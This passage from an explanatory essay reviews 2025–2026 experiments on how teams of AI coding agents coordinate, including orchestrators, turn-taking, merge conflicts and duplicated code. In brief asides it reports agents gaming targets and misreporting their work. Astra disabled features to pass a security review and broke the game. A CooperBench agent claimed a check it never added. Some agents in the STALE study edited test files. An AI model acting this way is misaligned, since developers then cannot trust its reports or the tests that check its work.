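When Spawn's developers asked another model, GPT-6 Astra, to fix the problems that a security review had found, it switched off the insecure features, and the whole game stopped working. Astra had met its target but harmed the product, as OS/360's programmers did when they saved memory by reading constantly from disk. Spawn's developers could undo the damage quickly, and nobody depends on a game for anything important. This style of development seemed to Willison to work surprisingly well for a game, but he had trouble imagining it where mistakes are more serious.

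### Does a person still have to hold the concepts?

These projects revived interest in Brooks among programmers. The engineer Geoffrey Litt wrote in October 2025 that he tried to "code like a surgeon", doing the important work himself while AI agents took the supporting roles in Brooks's surgical team. Wes McKinney, who created the data-analysis library pandas, argues in his essay *The Mythical Agent-Month* that the developers who do best will be those who can hold a project's conceptual model in their minds and decide what to leave out.

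McKinney had seen agents produce contradictory plans, overcomplicated solutions and large amounts of defensive code. When his own projects reached about 100,000 lines, the agents began to struggle with the bloated code that earlier agents had written. He expected development to break down after another 100,000 or 200,000 lines, although he said better models might soon make these problems outdated.

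Carlini's compiler ran into trouble at about the same size. But Bun's agents handled more than a million lines a few months later, with a better model, a very thorough test suite and an existing program to follow. In the SQLite experiment, the same models produced far less bloat once Cursor changed how they worked together, which suggests that bloated code is not inevitable with agents. The limit McKinney observed therefore depended on the model and how the work was organised, as well as on the size of the program.

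His claim about the conceptual model is harder to test. If it means that a person must keep the whole design in mind during construction, the SQLite rebuild is strong evidence against it, because Cursor left the agents to work from 835 pages of documentation. If it means that the concepts must originate with people, nearly all the successful builds are consistent with it. But developers chose many of those projects because existing software or good tests made the results easy to check, so the scarcity of original designs by agents may partly reflect what people have asked them to do. Spawn's agents already make many decisions about a new product, though players and developers still supply much of the direction.

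Fowler is more cautious than McKinney. He considers Brooks's conceptual integrity a lasting lesson, but wonders whether AI could make some duplication harmless. For instance, a bank that sells a product in several countries usually tries to build one complicated system that handles every country's rules. It might instead build a simple system for each country and use AI to keep them consistent. Fowler reports no trial of this idea.

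Fowler's most practical suggestion, made in *Recent Changes* in November 2026, is to have a model read an organisation's documents and code and draft a glossary, including any term that people use in different senses. Human experts then correct it, and the agents consult it when they write code. At the heating company, this could reveal the two meanings of "Away" before a customer's pipes froze, though someone would still have to decide whether to keep both. Fowler warns against forcing one standard glossary on a whole organisation, because departments often have good reasons to use a word differently.

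Once someone has decided on a design rule, a program can often enforce it. The programmer Geoffrey Huntley wanted his agents to use a particular library for diagnostics. Written instructions were not reliable enough, so he added an automatic check that rejects any change that bypasses the library and returns instructions for correcting it. He reports that the agents then followed the rule every time. Such checks make a written design binding, at least for rules that a program can test.

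People may also need to understand a system for reasons other than its coherence. Fowler cites the researcher Margaret-Anne Storey's term *cognitive debt* for what builds up when a team loses its shared understanding faster than it can restore it. The programmer Armin Ronacher argues that programmers used to maintain that understanding by slowly reading each other's code and asking questions. An agent can change the storage layer without a conversation, whereas a programmer had to talk to the people who knew it, which sometimes revealed disagreements about how it worked.

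The loss matters most in large organisations. Chris Ford of Thoughtworks, whom Fowler quotes, says that one enthusiastic team can make almost anything work with agents because its members share a mental model, but that 200 people cannot work that way. If each team's agents faithfully follow that team's idea of the product, the company can repeat the heating controller's problem much faster than it would without agents.

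## Controlled tests of AI agents with and without a central agent, 2025–2026

Cursor's browser and Carlini's compiler were built with different models, instructions and tools, so comparing them cannot isolate the effect of having an agent in charge. Other researchers have run controlled tests in which agents organised in different ways attempt the same tasks.

### Five arrangements and six kinds of work

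Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared a single agent with four kinds of team. They used nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, ranging from small ones such as GPT-5 nano to GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. They tested 260 configurations across six sets of tasks.

In an *independent* team, the agents have no contact and a final step puts their answers together. In a *centralised* team, an orchestrator divides the task, then checks and combines the other agents' results. Members of a *decentralised* team debate until they agree, and a *hybrid* team has both an orchestrator and some direct discussion. Every arrangement had the same tools, instructions and total computation, so each member of a team had less of it than an agent working alone.

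| Tasks solved | One agent | Independent team | Centralised team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35% | 55% | 63% |
| Office work with 16 software tools | 63% | 56% | 62% |
| Finding information on the web | 32% | 21% | 32% |
| Crafting objects in Minecraft | 57% | 17% | 28% |
| Fixing reported software faults | 52% | 44% | 51% |
| Working at a computer's command line | 34% | 35% | 28% |

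Decentralised teams did slightly better than either a single agent or a centralised team on office work (66%) and web searches (35%).

Financial analysis divides well because one agent can read the news about a merger while another studies the companies' filings and a third looks at their operations. Crafting tasks are harder to divide well. A single agent made a diorite wall by looking up the recipe, moving the stone to the crafting grid and crafting the wall. A centralised team assigned one agent to the recipe and another to the inventory, although finding the recipe took one quick search and every agent could already see the inventory. The extra messages used up computation the team needed for crafting.

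Across the six sets, a single agent solved an average of 45.5% of the tasks and a centralised team solved 44%, so an orchestrator had no general advantage at equal cost. The study's most reliable pattern was that teams rarely helped once a single agent could solve about 45% of a set. Kim and colleagues titled the July 2026 journal version "Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration".

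Most of these tasks do not involve parts that have to fit together. The software faults are an exception, and their scores measure compatibility. However, each configuration attempted only 20 faults, so its score is uncertain by about 20 percentage points either way.

Kim and colleagues also mixed strong and weak models on the web searches. Strong workers with a weak orchestrator did better than weak workers with a strong one in all three model families. Lin had concluded from rebuilding SQLite that using the best model matters most for the planner. The results are compatible, because finding a fact on the web requires few decisions that constrain other agents.

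### What the figure of 17.2 measures

The study is often cited for finding that independent agents amplify errors 17.2 times and centralised ones 4.4 times. Kim and colleagues define error amplification in two ways, and these figures do not refer to wrong answers.

The simpler definition divides a team's failure rate by that of a single agent. In the table's averages, a single agent fails on 54.5% of the tasks, an independent team on 62% and a centralised team on 56%. The independent team's amplification is therefore 62 / 54.5, or about 1.14, and the centralised team's is 1.03. This ratio cannot reach 17.2, because a single agent already fails on more than half the tasks.

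The larger figures are estimates, based on the text the agents produce, of how much extra work coordination failures cause. After Kim and colleagues controlled for other features of the teams, such as their efficiency, this measure had no significant independent effect on success. The larger figures are therefore weak evidence that a central agent prevents bad results.

The count of contradictions is more relevant to coherence. It covers cases where an agent makes two incompatible claims about the same subject or draws a conclusion that violates its own premises. The rate was 12 to 19% for single agents, 17% for independent teams, 11.5% for decentralised teams and 9% for centralised teams. Contradiction is a failure of conceptual unity, so a central agent seems to have improved unity, at least in written answers.

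### Two agents, two features

*CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether two agents' parts of a program fit together. In each of its 652 tasks, two agents add different features to the same open-source library. The features are compatible, but their code usually overlaps. For example, one agent might change how the program saves images while the other adds backups to that process. The agents work on separate copies and can message each other at any time. The researchers then merge the copies and run the tests for both features.

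Pairs of agents using GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded on about 25% of the tasks, roughly half the rate of a single agent building both features. On 46 selected tasks where pairs did unusually well, the success rate fell from 68.6% with two agents to 46.5% with three and 30% with four.

The agents spent up to a fifth of their actions on messages. The messages reduced clashes over the same lines of code but did not significantly increase success. Khatua and colleagues explain this result by distinguishing *spatial* coordination, which settles who edits which lines, from *semantic* coordination, which settles what the code should do. In one case, two agents successfully divided the lines between them but never discussed the values their code should use. The heating company's teams could likewise agree on who edits which file without discussing what "Away" means.

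The researchers also read 50 failed runs. In 42% of them, the main cause was that one agent carried on as if the other's work did not exist, even though the other had clearly described it. In another 32%, an agent did not do what it had promised. One agent reported adding a check at lines 100 to 104, but the merged program contained no such check. Its partner could not have verified the claim because it had no access to the first agent's copy of the program.

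Newer models alone have not closed the gap between one agent and two. *Relic* (2026) repeats part of the test with Claude Opus 4.6. One agent completed 26 of 47 pairs of features, while two agents in the ordinary arrangement completed 13. Under Relic, a system in which each agent owns a feature and neither leads, two agents completed 28. Better organisation therefore recovered the loss without a central agent, though 28 is too close to 26 to show that two agents did better than one.

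Putting one agent in charge of everything does not guarantee success either. *WideSWE* (2026) tests agents on 120 real changes that each affect several code repositories. The best of seven configurations completed 42.5%. Agents overlooked necessary changes, or recognised them but left them unfinished. Handling each repository in a separate run recovered some of the omitted work but did not raise the success rate.

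### Two requests for the same code

Agents in CooperBench know that they are teammates, but in a large company, two people may give requests to their own agents without knowing about each other. *Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases* (Mediratta, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) introduces ParallACT, a test of this situation with 155 pairs of requests for 11 open-source programs.

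The 155 pairs of requests include 70 *complementary* pairs, in which the two pieces of work have to share an interface, and 85 *contradictory* pairs, in which both requests change the same code. Simply merging separate solutions to a contradictory pair fails, although a single piece of code can satisfy both requests. The researchers checked this for every contradictory pair by running the tests on each separate solution, the merged solutions and a joint solution. They wrote 27 of the 155 pairs themselves, and GPT 5.6 Sol generated the other 128, which people then reviewed.

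One contradictory pair of requests concerns a function in Ansible, a program for configuring computers, that checks whether a variable name is valid. One request was to make the function reject accented letters and reserved words such as "True". The other was to add an option to accept names with dots, provided every part between the dots is valid. Two agents worked at the same time, and one rewrote the function without the new option while the other added the option to the old version. Each version passed its own tests, but neither Git nor a merging model could combine them correctly. The joint solution splits a name at the dots and applies the new rules to each part.

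The researchers ran Claude Opus 4.8 on 50 contradictory and 35 complementary pairs. They ran three open-weight models, each in two agent programs, on all 155 pairs. The table shows the percentage of pairs for which the final program passed the tests that counted.

| Arrangement | Opus 4.8, contradictory | Opus 4.8, complementary | Open-weight, contradictory | Open-weight, complementary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
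| One agent with both requests | 62 | 86 | 60 | 72 |
| Orchestrator with both requests, two workers | 58 | 77 | 46 | 59 |
| Two agents at once, both requests each, with messages | 56 | 83 | 48 | 71 |
| Two agents in turn, one request each | 54 | 77 | 60 | 71 |
| Two agents at once, one request each, with messages | 32 | 77 | 28 | 64 |
| The same without messages, but aware of each other | 26 | 60 | 19 | 58 |
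| The same, unaware of each other | 16 | 57 | 19 | 53 |

The row for agents that had one request each and could message each other shows the variant that worked best for Opus. That variant required the agents to exchange plans at set points.

Poor programming does not explain the gap. In another condition, two unaware agents could run the tests for their own requests. Each passed its own tests in 98% of the contradictory pairs, but the combined code satisfied both requests in only 38%. One agent with both requests and both sets of tests satisfied both in 98%.

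In 58% of the contradictory failures, both halves worked separately but not together. Nearly all of these caused a merge conflict, which Git reports, so a company would normally notice and assign somebody to resolve it. Complementary failures were harder to notice because more than half of them merged without conflict, even though the two sides of the interface used different names, inputs or data formats.

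The researchers selected pairs that conflict, so ParallACT measures compatibility under difficult conditions and cannot show how often parallel work goes wrong in practice.

### An orchestrator that may not touch the code

The orchestrator in ParallACT received both requests but had to give each to a separate worker and was not allowed to edit code. It could choose what to tell the workers and whether they worked at the same time or one after the other.

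With Opus, this arrangement succeeded on 29 of the 50 contradictory pairs, compared with 31 for one agent that did everything. The difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.69), as could the difference on complementary pairs. A capable model apparently kept most of the benefit of knowing both requests without writing any code. The arrangement cost 58% more than the single agent on the contradictory pairs.

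Delegating hurt the open-weight models much more. Their success rate fell from 60% to 46% on contradictory pairs and from 72% to 59% on complementary ones, and both drops are statistically significant. An orchestrator can help the workers only with what it notices and passes on, so a weaker model may see all the work and still leave them poorly informed.

The rules also handicapped the orchestrator by making it give the two requests to different workers even when both concerned the same function. Cursor tells its planners to avoid dividing work this way. The orchestrator might have done better if it could have given both Ansible requests to one worker. But it was free to run the workers in turn, so some of its success may be due to the order of work.

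### Taking turns and talking

Taking turns worked surprisingly well, even though each agent saw only its own request. The first agent finished its request, and the second then started from the changed code. Opus succeeded on 54% of the contradictory pairs this way, and the open-weight models matched their single-agent score of 60%. The finished code contained enough of the first request for the second agent to preserve it, an advantage the builders of Reims Cathedral also had.

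Letting each agent have a second turn raised the cost by about 60% for Opus on contradictory pairs and did not increase success. Giving the agents the history of earlier edits doubled the share of handovers in which an agent removed at least half of the lines its predecessor had just added, from 15% to 30%. The researchers had expected the history to discourage agents from undoing each other's work. Agents that saw a recent edit by somebody else often mistook it for a failed attempt at their own request. Without the history, they sometimes accepted the same code as the way the program worked and extended it.

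Turn-taking becomes slow in a large group, because the last of 100 agents has to wait for 99 others. Agents that work at the same time need another way to coordinate, and messages were a poor substitute for taking turns. Mediratta and colleagues found that Opus agents sent messages early, but recipients never read about a third of them and read fewer than a quarter before making their first edit.

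In contradictory pairs, 88% of the agents' conversations concerned the disputed code and 59% reached a concrete agreement. But 61% of the runs with an agreement ended in a merge conflict, often because both agents edited the same function to carry out the agreed design.

Conversations were more useful when each agent also had the other's request. The agents then assigned the disputed code to one of the two in 85% of conversations. Runs with an assigned owner succeeded 61% of the time, compared with 29% without one. Easier pairs of requests may also make it easier to agree on an owner, so this difference does not prove that ownership caused the success. It does suggest that giving one agent authority over a contested function may be enough, without having that agent direct the whole project.

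Resolving merge conflicts afterwards helped little. A model trained to do this raised the success rate of unaware Opus agents on contradictory pairs from 14% to 16%, and that of the open-weight models from 9% to 19%. But it had only half a billion parameters, far fewer than the models whose work it merged. A fairer test of integration at the end would give a strong model both requests and both finished versions.

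### The stale price

Xia, Wu and Park (2026), in *Passes Alone, Fails Together*, studied changes that break the program without causing a merge conflict that would alert people to the problem. Their example is a shop's price service, which reads and writes prices in a database.

One agent speeds up the service by adding a *cache*, a store of recently used prices. The service copies a price into the cache the first time somebody asks for it, then answers later requests from the copy. The agent also makes the function that updates a price delete the old copy. Meanwhile, a second agent adds a function that updates many prices at once by writing directly to the database.

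Suppose an item costs 100. A customer looks it up, and the service caches the price. The shop then uses the new bulk update function to reduce the price to 80, but the next customer still sees 100 because the function did not clear the cache. Each change is correct on its own, and Git finds no conflict because they affect different lines. The changes are incompatible because the first agent's change added an unwritten rule to the interface that every price update must clear the cache. The second agent had no way of knowing about this rule.

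Xia and colleagues built a test called STALE to measure such failures. They took 12 real functions from Django, a web framework, and wrote changes that renamed a function, added a required input or altered the type of its result. An agent using GPT-5.5 wrote code that relied on the old version, and the combined code failed in 105 of 108 runs (97%). When the agent first received a short, accurate message about the change, 89 of 108 runs (82%) succeeded. The test used no central agent, but the researchers wrote the message themselves and knew exactly what information the agent needed.

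The results on real projects were very different. The researchers also collected 417 pairs of changes that Django's developers had accepted and had agents redo them separately. Only one of the 834 runs produced a failure that was absent when each change was tested alone.

An earlier version of the grading had suggested many more failures. It ran only one task's tests on each separate change but both tasks' tests on the combination, so when a change broke the other task's test by itself, the merge appeared to be the cause. Some agents had also edited the test files. Nearly all the apparent failures disappeared once the researchers discarded those edits and ran the same tests every time.

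The 834 runs, which produced one failure, used changes that developers had already reviewed and may have made compatible. The researchers also left out pairs with textual conflicts, so the result does not show that parallel work is safe. The 97% comes from changes the researchers designed to break other code. The rate in ordinary work before review is still unknown, but it matters for deciding how much a company should spend on an integrator.

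### A plan before or a warning during the work

A company can look for such dependencies before the agents start or watch for conflicts while they work. In *Verifying Coordination in Parallel Coding Agents*, Muku (2026) used a test called NP-Bench to compare both approaches with no coordination. Muku's planner takes a list of the files each task will change and the interfaces it relies on. It separates tasks that change the same file and schedules interface changes before the work that depends on them.

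In the main experiment, one agent renamed an invoice's "amount" field and changed it from dollars to whole cents, while a second agent wrote code to add up invoices. Without coordination, the second agent used the old field every time. A warning that a teammate might be editing the file made no difference. When the planner told the second agent about the new field in advance, Claude Opus 4.8 succeeded in all 15 runs, OpenAI's GPT-5-Codex in all five, and the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 in three of five.

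This is good evidence that a vague warning is useless, but not that planning is better than detection, because the planner's instructions came earlier and also included the exact change, which the warning left out. A detailed but late warning would have separated the effects of timing and information, but Muku did not test one. Muku also built the planner and wrote the lists of files and interfaces by hand, and compiling such lists is much of an architect's work.

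### Being one agent or knowing everything

A single agent given both requests has all the information, unlike either of two agents given one request each. Comparing 62% with 16% therefore cannot show whether a design needs one mind or whether everyone working on it needs to know the same things.

The other conditions in ParallACT help to separate these explanations. For Opus on contradictory pairs, success rises in steps:

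- from 16% to 32% when two unaware agents learn of each other and can exchange messages at set points
- from 32% to 56% when each also receives the other's request and an instruction to solve both together
- from 56% to 62% when one agent replaces the two.

Most of the gap closes before the work passes to a single agent. That last step amounts to three pairs out of 50 and could be due to chance. For the open-weight models, the same steps add 9, 20 and 12 points, and the last is statistically significant. A single agent therefore has some advantage even when two agents have the same information, but missing information and poor communication explain more of the failure.

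*The Specification Gap* (2026) separates the two factors more directly. It varies whether one agent or two write a *class* (a unit of code that combines data with the functions that use it) and whether they can see the code that sets up the data.

| Loss compared with one fully informed agent | Setup code visible | Setup code hidden |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | – | 11.2 points |
| Two agents | 15.7 points | 31.0 points |

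In this experiment, dividing the work hurt results somewhat more than hiding information did, and the two losses roughly added up. The results may differ from ParallACT's because the task required biased agents to agree on the same data structures. Missing information also did more harm when the written specification was less complete, so a good specification replaced part of what a single agent would have known.

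These experiments give some support to Brooks's preference for one mind, but more to sharing the relevant decisions. ParallACT mainly varies how much of the design an integrator can see. Its tasks are short and people set every goal, so it cannot show whether an integrator needs to stay for years or have aims of its own.

Muku also ran a small experiment on continuity between agents' sessions. A program had two equally plausible modules for checking users' identities, and the team had decided to use only one, but nothing in the code showed which. New agents chose the wrong module every time when they had no written record of the decision and never when they had one, with five runs for each of two Claude models. Unlike most of these tests, this one measures a simple form of conceptual unity, since both modules would have worked.

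### Measuring duplication and drift

A program can pass its tests and still lack conceptual unity, as the bloated copies of SQLite from Cursor's old system did. ParallACT contains a smaller example. One agent had to teach Vuls, a security scanner, to recognise a type of network switch, and another had to choose software labels based on the device recognised. The second agent did not know about the first, so it wrote its own code to recognise the switch. A program that kept both versions would have listed the device twice. When each agent knew that another was working on a related request, the combined program passed.

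Several researchers now measure such duplication directly. *Do Coding Agents Reuse Existing Code or Reinvent the Wheel?* (2026) defines a reuse rate as the share of suitable existing functions that an agent's new code calls. If a program already has four functions that a task needs and the agent calls three, the rate is 75%. The paper also distinguishes functions the agent never found from functions it read but did not use. A better index or an orchestrator's advice might solve the problem of finding functions, but getting the agent to use the ones it has read requires a rule or somebody who can reject the change.

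*SlopCodeBench* (2026) follows agents as they repeatedly extend the same program. It measures *verbosity*, meaning duplicated or needlessly long code, and *structural erosion*, which occurs when agents keep adding logic to existing functions until these become too large to work on. To measure erosion, it weights each function by its number of possible paths times the square root of its length in lines. A function with 20 paths and 100 lines has a weight of 20 × √100 = 200. Five functions with four paths and 20 lines each have the same total paths and lines, but a combined weight of only about 89.

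Findings are mixed on whether agents damage a program's structure. Ghimire and Damian cite research in which agents' code eroded faster than people's during long tasks, and another study that found no change in the number of structural warning signs after Java projects adopted agents. People supervise real projects, which may explain the difference. Better models may not solve the problem. Ghimire and Damian also cite work in which more capable models tended to write more bloated and more tightly connected code, even with detailed instructions. Giving a model an architecture document made its code follow the intended design more closely.

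Researchers could apply these measures to the different arrangements in ParallACT to test whether a central agent improves conceptual unity. But a search for duplicate code would still miss clashes such as the one between the heating company's two "Away" functions.

System-level trade-offs are even further from what these tests measure. CooperBench and ParallACT count a run as successful only if it fully satisfies both requests, so an agent gains nothing by doing one job less well to benefit the whole system. A suitable test would give one agent a target for battery life and another a target for comfort, then score the house's temperature and running cost.
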